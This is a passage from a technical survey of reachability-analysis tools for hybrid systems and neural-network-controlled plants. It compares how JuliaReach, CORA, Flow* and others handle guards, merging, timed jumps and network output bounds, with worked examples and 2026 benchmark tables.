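JuliaReach's fast times are useful only if its error intervals are valid, which Qian and Platzer give reason to doubt. They wrote a proof checker in the programming language Lean that independently repeats the contraction test, and applied it to 17 runs of Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach. The checker accepted all eight Ariadne runs and rejected all nine from the other two tools, including JuliaReach's Laub–Loomis analyses with its 2026 competition settings.

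A rejected run can still have produced correct sets, but Qian and Platzer also found incorrect ones. They ran `validated_integ2`, the function behind TMJets21b, on x′ = x² from x = 1 with a loose tolerance of 10⁻³. At time 1/8, its upper bound was 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ below the exact value of 8/7, and the function gave no warning. On the same equation, Flow* reported a system as safe although one trajectory exceeds the limit by about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

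These errors are tiny, but they can still invalidate a proof. JuliaReach used TMJets21b on every plant in the table above, so a project that needs a strict guarantee should check JuliaReach's results independently or use Ariadne where it is fast enough.

### Disturbances that change over time

JuliaReach took 32 seconds on the traffic scenario with the errors in steering and acceleration held constant, so its guarantee is weaker than CORA's, which covers errors that vary over time. JuliaReach's Taylor model treats each error like an initial value, as a single unknown number in the polynomial, so it cannot represent a disturbance that varies freely. CORA can handle such disturbances because its linear system already has an uncertain input.

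The difference can be large for an undamped oscillator x″ = −x + w that starts at rest at x = 0, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. If w is constant, x never exceeds 0.2. If w switches sign in time with the oscillation, x can reach 2.0 after five full periods. A proof that assumes a constant w would miss these larger values of x.

A sampled controller does not cause this problem, because TMJets can treat its output as an unknown constant within each control period without weakening the guarantee. TMJets still cannot give guarantees under wind, sensor noise that acts between samples, or other continuously varying disturbances.

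## Handling discrete jumps: guards, merging and timed switches

Support functions, zonotopes and Taylor models bound the motion within one mode. To handle a jump, a tool must also compute which of the reachable states satisfy the guard. Intersecting a set with a guard is difficult with all three representations, and any error carries over into the next mode.

### One jump, step by step

Suppose the bouncing ball from the background section starts at rest between 4.9 and 5.1 m and keeps 0.8 of its speed at each impact. It first lands between 0.9995 and 1.0197 s, at a speed between 9.805 and 10.003 m/s. Iraky and Sogokon demonstrate TERA on nearly the same example, except that the ball starts with a downward speed of up to 0.2 m/s.

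The tool first computes a flowpipe with steps of 0.01 s as if there were no floor. Frehse describes this as a common heuristic: the tool applies the invariant afterwards and stops once a set lies completely outside it. The jump then takes six steps:

1. Find the pieces of the flowpipe that touch the guard. Here there are three, covering 0.99–1.00 s, 1.00–1.01 s and 1.01–1.02 s.
2. Intersect each piece with the guard and the old invariant. This leaves states with x = 0 and a range of downward velocities.
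3. Apply the reset v := −0.8v. The ball now moves upwards at 7.844 to 8.002 m/s.
4. Intersect the result with the invariant of the new mode. The ball has only one mode, so nothing changes. In other models, this step can remove states or rule out the jump altogether.
5. Merge the three results into one set, or into a few.
6. Check whether earlier sets already cover the result. If they don't, start a new flowpipe from it.

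If the guard and invariants are linear inequalities and the reset has the form Rx + w, the tool needs only one intersection per piece. Before the analysis starts, it combines the guard, the old invariant and the condition that Rx + w satisfies the new invariant into a single polyhedron. For the ball, this polyhedron is x = 0 with v ≤ 0.

### Cutting a set along the guard

The shape that encloses each piece determines how much precision the intersection loses. In the first of the three pieces, the velocity ranges from −9.712 to −9.810 m/s, but only the fastest of these states have reached the floor. A box bounds height and velocity separately, so its intersection with x = 0 contains the whole velocity range. An octagon also bounds v − x, which removes nearly all the velocities that do not occur at the floor.

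| Shape around each piece | Impact speed over all three pieces (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 9.805 to 10.003 |
| Octagon | 9.804 to 10.005 |
| Box | 9.712 to 10.006 |

SpaceEx uses template polyhedra like these at guards, so its precision there depends mainly on the template directions.

Zonotopes are harder to cut because they are symmetric about their centre, and a cut usually destroys the symmetry. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, point out that there is no best zonotope around the intersection. For example, cutting a square diagonally leaves a triangle. Three different parallelograms, each with twice the triangle's area, contain it, but they overlap only in the triangle, which is not a zonotope.

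Converting the zonotope to inequalities first would make the cut exact, but it can produce far too many inequalities. *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on their number on the order of m · C(m, n − 1) for m generators in n dimensions, where C(m, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the m generators. With 50 generators in 10 dimensions, C(50, 9) alone is about 2.5 billion.

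*Zonotope/Hyperplane Intersection for Hybrid Systems Reachability Analysis* (Girard and Le Guernic, 2008) gives a method that avoids this conversion when the guard is a hyperplane a·x = b. To find how far the intersection extends in a direction ℓ, the tool maps every state x to the pair (a·x, ℓ·x). The zonotope becomes a polygon and the guard becomes a vertical line. The highest point where the line meets the polygon gives the exact bound in direction ℓ. The tool repeats this for each direction it needs.

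CORA still uses this method and chooses the directions automatically. It projects the last zonotope before the guard onto the guard and finds the projection's main axes by principal component analysis.

Another remedy, used by Bogomolov and colleagues, is to compute the flowpipe first for only the variables that appear in the guard, then add the others only where a piece of the flowpipe touches the guard. They tested this on systems with up to 1,024 variables.

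The method can also project the guard onto each variable separately, but this may lose precision. Suppose every variable in a box lies between 1 and 5, and the guard requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ ≤ 1.5. In the true intersection, x₂ is at most 3. Projecting the guard onto x₂ alone gives no limit, so the computed range for x₂ still extends to 5. Computing the intersection over x₁ and x₂ together gives the correct limit and still leaves out variables that do not appear in the guard.

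### Exact intersections

A constrained zonotope avoids the loss of precision by adding linear equations between the factors ξᵢ. If we ignore a small margin for curvature, the ball's second piece is

x = 0.046 + 0.1ξ₁ + 0.049ξ₂ and v = −9.859 + 0.049ξ₂,

where ξ₁ stands for the starting height and ξ₂ for the time within the step. To intersect this set with the floor, the tool only has to add the equation 0.1ξ₁ + 0.049ξ₂ = −0.046. The result is exact and keeps the link between height and velocity. However, finding how far the set extends in some direction now requires a linear program, and more jumps add more equations.

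Other set types extend this idea. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) adds factors that can only be −1 or 1, so one set can hold several separate pieces. Testing whether such a set is empty requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which can take time exponential in the number of these factors. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) gives exact intersection formulas for a version that can also represent curved sets. For guards with curved boundaries, Huang and colleagues suggest constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can represent the intersection exactly as a single set.

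Kochdumper and Althoff list several ways to handle guards with sparse polynomial zonotopes. The simplest encloses the set in an ordinary zonotope and uses the existing methods, while others map the set onto the guard without computing a geometric intersection. They conclude that the best method depends on the system.

### Taylor models and domain contraction

A Taylor model describes states through parameters, so the tool can look for the parameter values that lead to the guard. Ignoring its error interval, the height in the ball's second piece is

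x = 5 + 0.1z − 4.905t², with z between −1 and 1 and t between 1.00 and 1.01.

The ball is on the floor only if z = 49.05t² − 50, which lies between −0.95 and 0.04 during this time step. The tool can therefore discard values of z outside this range. This operation, called domain contraction, shrinks the box of parameters and leaves the polynomial unchanged.

The smaller box still contains false combinations, such as z = 0.04 and t = 1.00, which give a height of about 0.1 m. *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* therefore combines domain contraction with range over-approximation, which encloses the polynomial set in a simpler shape that the tool can intersect with the guard.

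After the intersection, Flow* merges the pieces into a box or a parallelotope, which is a box with slanted sides. A parallelotope is more accurate but takes longer to compute. Immler and colleagues report that boxes were precise enough for the proof on a spacecraft benchmark in 2018.

### Merging the branches

If a tool starts a separate flowpipe from each of the ball's three pieces, and every later flowpipe also touches the floor with three pieces, five bounces produce 3⁵ = 243 branches. Clustering avoids this growth by merging the pieces into one or a few sets before the next flowpipe starts.

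For this ball, merging loses no precision in the velocities, because the three velocity ranges adjoin. But it loses the link between velocity and time. A ball dropped from higher up lands later and faster, while the merged set combines every landing time with every speed. The effect is visible in the ball's height 1.5 s after the drop, even with exact intersections:

| Treatment of the three pieces | Height at 1.5 s (m) | Width (m) |
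|---|---|---|
| Exact reachable set | 2.697 to 2.712 | 0.015 |
| Three separate branches | 2.668 to 2.744 | 0.076 |
| One merged branch | 2.636 to 2.777 | 0.141 |

The merged range is about nine times as wide as the exact range. Adding the clock as a state variable can preserve the link between time and state, but only if the merged set is stored as a shape whose sides need not be parallel to the axes, such as a zonotope rather than a box.

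### Recognising states already explored

The coverage check lets an analysis finish without a time limit. If the ball lost no speed at impact, it would land at the same speeds each time, and the states after the second bounce would already be covered. With a factor of 0.8, each bounce is slower than the last, so the check never succeeds.

Even for the lossless ball, the coverage check fails if the computed speed range is slightly wider at the second bounce than at the first. SpaceEx's STC scenario therefore checks coverage before merging, so the states added by merging can't cause a failure. Most tools also compare a new set with one earlier set at a time, so they can miss that several earlier sets cover it together. They do this because testing the new set against the union of all earlier sets takes much more computation.

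CORA used a similar check in 2026 to verify the three-vehicle platoon for unlimited time. The vehicles lose communication 10 to 20 s after it was last restored, and regain it within 20 s. At time 50, the developers enlarged the reachable set by 1% and continued from the larger set. Once a later set lay inside this enlarged set, no new states could be reached. The analysis took 162 s. JuliaReach has no result for this version.

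### Results on models with guards in 2026

The linear spacecraft benchmark has three modes. The spacecraft approaches a target, attempts a rendezvous once it is less than 100 m away, and may abort and drift without control. After an abort, it must not hit the target. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues vary the time of the abort and report these times in seconds, with a dash where a tool has no result:

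| Abort time (minutes) | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| No abort | 51.87 | 1.09 |
| Exactly 120 | 10.94 | 1.17 |
| Any time from 120 to 125 | 17.49 | 1.24 |
| Any time from 120 to 145 | 27.40 | 1.79 |
| Exactly 240 | 39.05 | 108 |
| Any time from 235 to 240 | 67.33 | — |
| Any time from 230 to 240 | 71.46 | — |
| Any time from 50 to 150 | 120 | — |
| Any time from 0 to 240 | 239 | — |

JuliaReach is much faster for aborts around 120 minutes, but only CORA completes the last four versions. JuliaReach handles a 25-minute window after minute 120 but fails on a 5-minute one before minute 240, so the width of the window does not fully explain its failures. A preliminary analysis by the organisers indicated that aborting is safe until about minute 250, so the late aborts probably leave less room for over-approximation.

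The tools also handle the guard differently. JuliaReach mostly uses boxes with a step of 0.04, but the abort at exactly 240 minutes required a step of 0.01 and a different clustering setting. When the abort time is uncertain, CORA first unites all sets that touch the guard, then uses constrained zonotopes to intersect the union with the guard. In the widest window, the abort is possible from the start, so with CORA's steps of at most 0.2 minutes, at least 1,200 sets satisfy the guard.

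In the gearbox benchmark, two gears mesh either without colliding or after bouncing off each other several times, depending on their starting state. A single set of states can also touch more than one guard at once. CORA verified the benchmark's two versions in 2.28 and 2.44 seconds, and JuliaReach in 2.89 and 3.15. However, the starting sets are much smaller than in the original problem, where the gear's position can vary across the full width of the spline. Covering that range would require splitting it into many small sets.

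Settings can greatly affect run time. On a 51-variable model of a powertrain with play between its parts, using the largest starting set, JuliaReach took 0.009 seconds and CORA took 227 seconds. JuliaReach's developers tuned the step size for each mode, between 0.002 and 0.03 seconds, while CORA used steps of 0.0001 seconds throughout.

Merging made a clear difference on the nonlinear version of the rendezvous, where an abort can happen at any time between minutes 120 and 150. The guard is simple, since it only limits the time. Geretti and colleagues report 37 seconds for CORA, 61 for JuliaReach and 141 for DynIbex. Ariadne did not finish because the abort window produced too many trajectories and it has no strategy for recombining them. JuliaReach merged the sets and enclosed them in separate zonotopes for position and velocity.

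In the Lotka–Volterra benchmark, a prey and a predator population follow a closed orbit, and the guard is a circle of radius 0.161 around the equilibrium. All trajectories cross the circle on one side of the orbit, but on the other side they pass so close to its edge that some cross it and others miss. Tools must find both the trajectories that enter and leave the circle once and those that do so twice. The box around the final sets must have an area below 0.01.

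| Tool | Time (s) | Final area |
|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 81 | 0.00025 |
| CORA | 9.6 | 0.0089 |
| DynIbex | 21 | 0.00065 |
| JuliaReach | 1.6 | 0.00009 |

All four tools succeeded, although CORA's area was close to the limit. JuliaReach split the starting set into five intervals per dimension and checked which sets were not strictly outside the circle. This is enough because the jump has no reset and the differential equation is the same on both sides. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a tool can detect near-tangential crossings, but it provides little evidence of how accurately the tool computes guard intersections when the motion changes after the jump.

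### Jumps at known times

If a jump depends only on a clock, the tool can calculate which pieces satisfy the guard without computing a geometric intersection. The brake benchmark has this structure. A motor pushes a brake caliper towards a disk, and a digital PI controller reads the caliper's position every 0.0001 s. The controller's output depends on the current position error and the sum of past errors. Over 0.1 s, the model takes 1,001 jumps, and the tool must prove that the caliper stays short of the disk.

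The automaton has one mode and one jump, which leads back to the same mode. Two of its variables, xₑ and x_c, hold the position error and the accumulated error. Between jumps, their derivatives are zero. If x₀ is the target position and T the sampling period, each jump sets

xₑ := x₀ − x and x_c := x_c + T(x₀ − x).

JuliaReach uses a special algorithm for such models, which Forets, Freire and Schilling (2020) present in *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions*. It keeps the clock separate from the other variables and works as follows:

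1. From the sampling period and the step size, calculate the numbers of the pieces during which the jump can happen.
2. Compute the flowpipe up to the last of these pieces with any suitable continuous algorithm.
3. Take the selected pieces, merge them if there are several, and apply the reset.
4. Start the next flowpipe from the result as if time were zero, then shift it to the correct time.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 until the time limit. With exact sampling times, each jump needs only one set, so there is no branching or merging.

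The choice of that set still matters because a flowpipe piece covers a whole time step, while the jump happens at a single instant. For example, suppose x′ = −x, x starts at 10, and a jump doubles x every second. With steps of 0.1 s, the last piece before the first jump contains values from 3.68 to 4.07, although x is 3.68 when the jump happens. Applying each jump to the whole piece multiplies the ratio of upper to lower bound by e^0.1, so the ratio reaches 2.7 after ten jumps.

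For linear systems with known parameters, the algorithm can avoid this error by computing the set at the exact time of the jump. For the brake, this made the final range of the motor current about 140,000 times narrower and increased computing time only from 1.08 to 1.15 seconds.

Real controllers do not sample at perfectly regular times. The benchmark's second version allows each reading to be up to 10⁻⁸ s early or 10⁻⁷ s late. These deviations do not accumulate, because every reading still follows the same clock. But the jump can now happen during several pieces, and merging them into one zonotope adds error. Forets and colleagues found that with this jitter, reducing the step from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ s narrowed the final current range only from 17.75 to 16.56, whereas without jitter the same change made it ten times narrower.

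With one uncertain physical parameter and no jitter, the algorithm took about 9 seconds, while an earlier analysis with Flow* took about 48,100. The earlier analysis was slower partly because it did not exploit the linear dynamics, treated the parameter as an extra variable, and modelled the periodic controller differently.

In 2026, JuliaReach was also much faster than CORA in the two versions with known parameters:

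| Version | CORA (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling times | 22.66 | 0.10 |
| Sampling jitter | 32.07 | 0.17 |
| Jitter and uncertain parameters, up to 0.08 s | 52.20 | 16.99 |

Analysis can still be slow even when jumps are timed. In another version of the platoon benchmark, communication fails and returns at fixed times. JuliaReach took 0.05 seconds to prove a loose distance limit using boxes. To prove a tighter limit, it needed octagonal directions and took 63 seconds, while CORA took 4 seconds.

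The sample-and-hold loop of a neural-network controller has the same structure as the brake model, so a library can reuse the clock calculations and the loop over flowpipes. But a neural controller's reset requires an enclosure of the network's output, whereas the PI controller's reset is a linear map, which the library can apply exactly to a zonotope. If the plant has its own guards, or the network chooses the mode, the library also needs the general methods for intersection and merging.

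## Bounding what the network can output

Each time a neural controller acts, the tool needs an enclosure of the network's outputs over all states in the current reachable set. Computing it does not involve the plant dynamics.

The available methods differ in speed, tightness and what they return. Some return only a set of possible outputs. Others return the output as a function of the input plus a bounded error, which preserves the link between each state and its control input for later steps.

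The motor controller from the background section is small enough to compare them by hand. It computes

u = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s − 1) − 1,

where s = −kx is the control signal before the limit applies. Suppose s can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The network cuts s off at ±1, so the true outputs run from −1 to 1.

### Intervals

The fastest method gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound and computes these bounds layer by layer. The two ReLUs receive inputs in [−1, 3] and [−3, 1], so their outputs lie in [0, 3] and [0, 1], and u lies in [−2, 2]. This interval is twice as wide as the true range. Its upper end combines an output of 3 from the first neuron, which requires s = 2, with an output of 0 from the second, which requires s ≤ 1, so the two can't occur together. The method also doesn't keep track of how u depends on s.

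### Zonotopes: one sloping band per neuron

The tool can compute the image of a zonotope under a layer's weight matrix and bias exactly, so only the activation functions introduce error. Let z be the input of a ReLU and [l, u] its range, where u now stands for the upper bound. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0, and if l ≥ 0, the output is z. Otherwise the neuron is undecided, and the tool replaces the ReLU with a line λz plus an error term.

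The difference ReLU(z) − λz equals −λz for negative z and (1 − λ)z for positive z. For a slope between 0 and 1, it is 0 at z = 0 and grows towards both ends of the range, where it reaches −λl and (1 − λ)u. The larger of these two values is smallest when they are equal, which gives

λ = u/(u − l).

The difference then lies between 0 and −lu/(u − l). The tool adds half of this maximum as a constant and covers the rest with a new factor ε between −1 and 1:

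ReLU(z) = λz + μ + με, with μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, gives the same rule. For l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 0.75 and the output is 0.75z + 0.375 ± 0.375.

The band has a quarter of the area of the interval box around the same graph. But it contains outputs down to −0.75, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) therefore calls the two shapes incomparable. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) adds two constraints that cut unnecessary corners off the band.

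In the motor controller, the first ReLU becomes 0.75(s + 1) + 0.375 ± 0.375 and the second 0.25(s − 1) + 0.375 ± 0.375. Subtracting the second from the first, and then 1, gives

u = 0.5s ± 0.75.

The zonotope gives an output range of ±1.75, only slightly narrower than with intervals, but for any particular s the output now lies in a band 1.5 wide instead of 4. The zonotope preserves the dependence between s and u because they share a factor. Each undecided neuron adds one generator.

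### What changes for tanh and sigmoid

A smooth activation function is not linear on any interval, so every neuron adds an error, however narrow its input range. JuliaReach uses an algorithm called DeepZ for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. For tanh and sigmoid, DeepZ takes the smaller of the derivatives at l and u as the slope λ. The function minus λz then never decreases between l and u, so its values at l and u bound the error.

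For tanh on [−1, 3], this rule gives about 0.01z + 0.107 ± 0.859. The range is exact, from tanh(−1) to tanh(3), but the slope is so small that the output hardly depends on z.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) instead chooses the slope that minimizes the error term. On the same interval, the best choice is 0.439z ± 0.323. This band allows outputs up to 1.64, which tanh cannot reach, but its error is less than half as large. On the narrower interval [−0.5, 0.5], the error is 0.069 with DeepZ's rule and 0.009 with the best slope. A library for control loops should also offer the minimum-error rule, because the plant analysis can use the link between input and output.

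### Linear bound propagation

CROWN bounds each neuron by two lines that need not be parallel. For an undecided ReLU, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. The method starts at the output and works backwards, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain:

1. Write the output as a linear combination of the last layer's neurons.
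2. For an upper bound, replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
3. Insert the formula for the neurons' inputs, which depends linearly on the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's input remains.

A lower bound uses the lines the other way round. In the motor controller, the first ReLU has a positive coefficient and the second a negative one, so the upper bound is

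u ≤ 0.75(s + 2) − α(s − 1) − 1 = (0.75 − α)s + 0.5 + α.

With α = 0, the upper bound is 0.75s + 0.5. The lower bound, with a slope of 1 for the first neuron, is 0.75s − 0.5. The output therefore lies within 0.5 of 0.75s. This band is narrower than the zonotope's, but its overall range of ±2 is as wide as with intervals.

The lines in step 2 depend on each neuron's input range, so the tool must compute these ranges first. According to Li and colleagues, running the same backward pass for each neuron, as if it were the output, gives the tightest ranges. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

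Alpha-CROWN treats the slopes α as free parameters and improves them by gradient ascent. For the motor controller, the best upper and lower bounds have α = 0.75 and equal 1.25 and −1.25 for every s, so the range shrinks from ±2 to ±1.25. But the optimised bounds no longer depend on s, so a tool that passes bounds on to a plant analysis should optimise the slopes for a narrow band instead, or keep both the original and the optimised bounds.

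Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool immrax sometimes forces the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. For a ReLU with the upper line described above, this gives the same band as the zonotope.

#### Splitting the input

If the bounds are too loose to prove a property, alpha-beta-CROWN halves the input set and bounds each half separately. Splitting the motor controller's input at s = 0 leaves one undecided neuron in each half, and the optimised bounds give the exact output ranges, [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. With several inputs, a common rule is to split the one with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound. Li and colleagues process tens of thousands of parts of the input set at once on a graphics processor.

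The method can bound any function, not only standard networks, if the tool has upper and lower bounding lines or planes for each operation in the function. Supported operations include sines, products and quotients, so the tool can treat the controller and a discrete-time plant model as one function.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked 13 tools on neural networks on their own, without a plant. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first and vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created vibecheck over two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple came ninth. It is a deliberately minimal tool that searches for a counterexample and then runs CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting.

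The competition awards points for proving or refuting properties within a time limit, not for computing tight bounds on the network's output. Its ranking is good evidence of how well a tool handles large networks, but it does not show which tool gives the best bounds for a control loop.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A curve can follow an activation function more closely than a line. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, fit a quadratic function to ten points on each neuron's graph and then bound the remaining error. For the ReLU on [−1, 3], the fit is

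0.134z² + 0.548z + 0.265,

with an error between −0.266 and 0.149. The band is 0.41 wide, compared with 0.75 for the best line.

ReLU also has a ready-made formula, u(z − l)²/(u − l)². It usually gives tighter results than the fit, but it loses accuracy when one end of the range is much farther from zero than the other. On [−1, 3], for example, its error band is 0.52 wide. A tool can try both and keep the one with the smaller error.

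With the fitted curves, the motor controller's output is 0.633s ± 0.414. The two neurons' quadratic terms cancel, which the tool can detect only because both terms refer to the same factor. In most networks they do not cancel, and the result is a curved set.

Finding the error bound takes more work for tanh and sigmoid. The tool evaluates the difference between the function and the fit at closely spaced points, then uses a bound on the derivative to limit how much the difference can change between those points. Kochdumper and colleagues choose the spacing so that this adds at most 0.001 to the error bound.

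A Taylor polynomial would avoid the fitting, but its series converges only within a limited distance of the expansion point. For tanh around z = 1, Xie and Alanwar's formula for sigmoids gives a distance of 1.86, while the interval [−1, 3] extends to a distance of 2. Their Chebyshev method covers such intervals and includes the first polynomial bound for softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1.

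Quadratic terms multiply from layer to layer, so the approximation needs some simplification for deep networks. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic fits in the first two layers and linear fits in the rest. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for control loops and can automatically refine the approximation of individual neurons. In VNN-COMP, it instead used a graphics processor to pass batches of ordinary zonotopes through the network.

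### Exact sets: stars and hybrid zonotopes

A ReLU network is linear on each region where no neuron changes between "on" and "off", so a tool can compute its output exactly by treating these regions separately. The usual set for this is the star set. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Pα ≤ q },

where c is a centre, the vᵢ are fixed vectors and the inequalities Pα ≤ q limit the factors α. A zonotope is the special case in which each factor lies between −1 and 1.

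At an undecided neuron, the tool splits the star into a part with z ≤ 0, where the output becomes 0, and a part with z ≥ 0, where it stays z. This produces three stars for the motor controller: u = −1 for s up to −1, u = s for s between −1 and 1, and u = 1 for s above 1. The fourth combination, with the first neuron off and the second on, is empty.

In the worst case, every undecided neuron doubles the number of stars, so 20 such neurons can produce over a million stars. NNV therefore starts with approximate stars. For each undecided ReLU, it adds a new factor for the output y and three inequalities: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These describe a triangle, the smallest convex shape containing the ReLU's graph between l and u. NNV uses exact stars only if the approximate ones do not settle whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues report that all of NNV's star methods run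 on the CPU, because finding the range of a star requires linear programs.

Exact splitting works for any piecewise-linear activation function. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) extends it from ReLU-like functions to staircase functions. *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Masara, 2023) covers exact and approximate rules, including rules for sigmoid.

A hybrid zonotope avoids the growing list of sets by using one of its two-valued factors for each undecided neuron, so the motor controller needs one set with two such factors. The number of combinations is the same, but the tool doesn't deal with them until it queries the set.

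Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes for recurrent ReLU networks, which feed part of their internal state back into the next step. Each additional time step can add undecided neurons, so the method lets the user limit the number of two-valued factors. To stay within the limit, the algorithm ranks the undecided neurons of all layers by the area of their triangles, −lu/2, and replaces some of the exact graphs with convex shapes. The computed sets contain pairs of initial and later states, which preserves the link to the input. The method assumes that a recurrent network also describes the plant, so a library for differential equations cannot use it directly.

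### Quadratic constraints

A different approach describes each neuron by inequalities that are quadratic in its input z and output y. For ReLU, the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 are exact. For tanh, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) generates candidate inequalities from sample points, then proves that they hold on the whole input range by writing suitable polynomials as sums of squares, which cannot be negative.

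A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices, combines the inequalities of all neurons. It returns an upper bound on the network's output in each direction the user chooses. Even with exact ReLU conditions, the result is an over-approximation, so Khalife and colleagues also add constraints that link several ReLUs.

The matrix has one row for each input and each neuron, plus one more. The quadrotor controller has 12 inputs and 192 neurons, so its matrix has 205 rows, and the tool has to solve one such program per direction in each control period. The output is a plain polytope, so the method is better suited to checking the safety of the network alone than to analyzing a long control loop.

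### What each method returns

The table gives the results for the motor controller. A dash means that the developers do not mention support for graphics processors.

| Method | Output for a given s | Overall range | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | No link to s | ±2 | Yes |
| Zonotopes | 0.5s ± 0.75 | ±1.75 | Yes |
| CROWN with slopes 0 and 1 | 0.75s ± 0.5 | ±2 | Yes |
| Alpha-CROWN, optimised for range | No link to s | ±1.25 | Yes |
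| Polynomial zonotopes | 0.633s ± 0.414 | ±1.68 | — |
| Star sets with triangles | 0.75s ± 0.5, narrower for s beyond ±1 | ±1.25 | Not in NNV |
| Exact star sets | Exact | ±1 | Not in NNV |
| Hybrid zonotopes | Exact | ±1 | — |

The second column matters most for joining the network to a plant. A Taylor model can incorporate a linear or polynomial function of the state plus an error interval, and a zonotope can incorporate a linear one. Exact stars preserve the output's full dependence on the state, but each star then needs its own flowpipe. Polynomial zonotopes give the narrowest single band here, but CROWN is better for large networks because it runs on graphics processors.

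### Layers and architectures

| Tool | Architectures | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | Fully connected, convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, GELU, hardtanh, softmax |
| NNV | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph, binary, neural differential equations | ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, saturated linear |
| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor |
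| CORA | Fully connected, convolutional, residual | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid |
| nnenum | Fully connected, convolutional, some residual | ReLU |
| JuliaReach | Fully connected | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid |

auto_LiRPA is the Python library behind alpha-beta-CROWN and CROWN-Reach. It accepts any PyTorch model made of supported operations, so users can also combine layers in ways that the table does not list. NNV's range is wide as well. NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists 48 layer types and shows that the tool calls CORA for neural differential equations.

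A library may store a layer that its algorithms cannot bound. JuliaReach's Architecture module has types for pooling layers and leaky ReLU, but its DeepZ algorithm handles neither. JuliaReach's documented forward methods also do not include CROWN. ModelVerification, another Julia toolbox, has both zonotope-style propagation and CROWN, so a developer could add CROWN's linear bounds while still working in Julia.

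These gaps matter little for the ARCH-COMP benchmarks because all of their controllers are feedforward networks. For a controller with memory, a developer would have to start from auto_LiRPA, NNV or PyRAT, or write the missing layers. Adding a layer to NNV is fairly simple because, according to NNV's *Layer Types*, each layer type supplies one function that evaluates a point and another that propagates a set.

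## Joining network and plant without losing dependencies

Take the plant x′ = u with a control period of 0.25 and a controller with two ReLU neurons:

u = 2 ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x).

This network computes u = −2x. The state starts between −1 and 1, and because u stays constant during a period, the state at the end of the period is x + 0.25u. Three calculations of the reachable set give very different answers:

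- In the exact calculation, the new state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The half-width of the set halves in every period and is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 after four.
- If the tool passes on only the network's output range, it has u between −2 and 2 and no record of which u belongs to which x. The new state is x ± 0.5, with a half-width of 1.5. In the next period the output range is ±3, and the half-width becomes 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. It grows by half each time and reaches 1.5⁴ = 5.06.
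- If the tool relaxes each ReLU to a sloping band, ReLU(x) becomes 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25 and ReLU(−x) becomes −0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. Together they give u = −2x ± 1. The new state is x + 0.25(−2x ± 1) = 0.5x ± 0.25, with a half-width of 0.75. The bands narrow as the set shrinks, so the half-width falls by a quarter each time and reaches 0.75⁴ = 0.316.

| Periods | Exact | Output range only | Linear function of x plus error |
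|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 2.25 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 | 0.316 |

The second calculation already uses the exact output range, so a better network verifier would not help. The third uses a looser range, since −2x ± 1 allows outputs up to ±3, but it accounts for the control pushing each state back towards zero.

Splitting the starting set can partly offset the loss. With ten equal parts, the second method ends at ±0.56 instead of ±5.06, because each part starts at a tenth of the width. But the width of each part still grows by half every period, so a longer horizon needs more parts.

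### Errors that the control would correct

The third calculation also depends on how the tool stores the error. After the first period the state is 0.5z ± 0.25, where z is the starting state. In the second period the controller reads the whole state, including the ±0.25 error, and pushes the error back towards zero too. If the tool stores the error as a plain interval, as a basic Taylor model does, it has to allow for a control that pushes the error outwards. The half-width is then 0.81 instead of 0.56 after the second period, and 1.93 after the fourth, almost twice that of the starting set.

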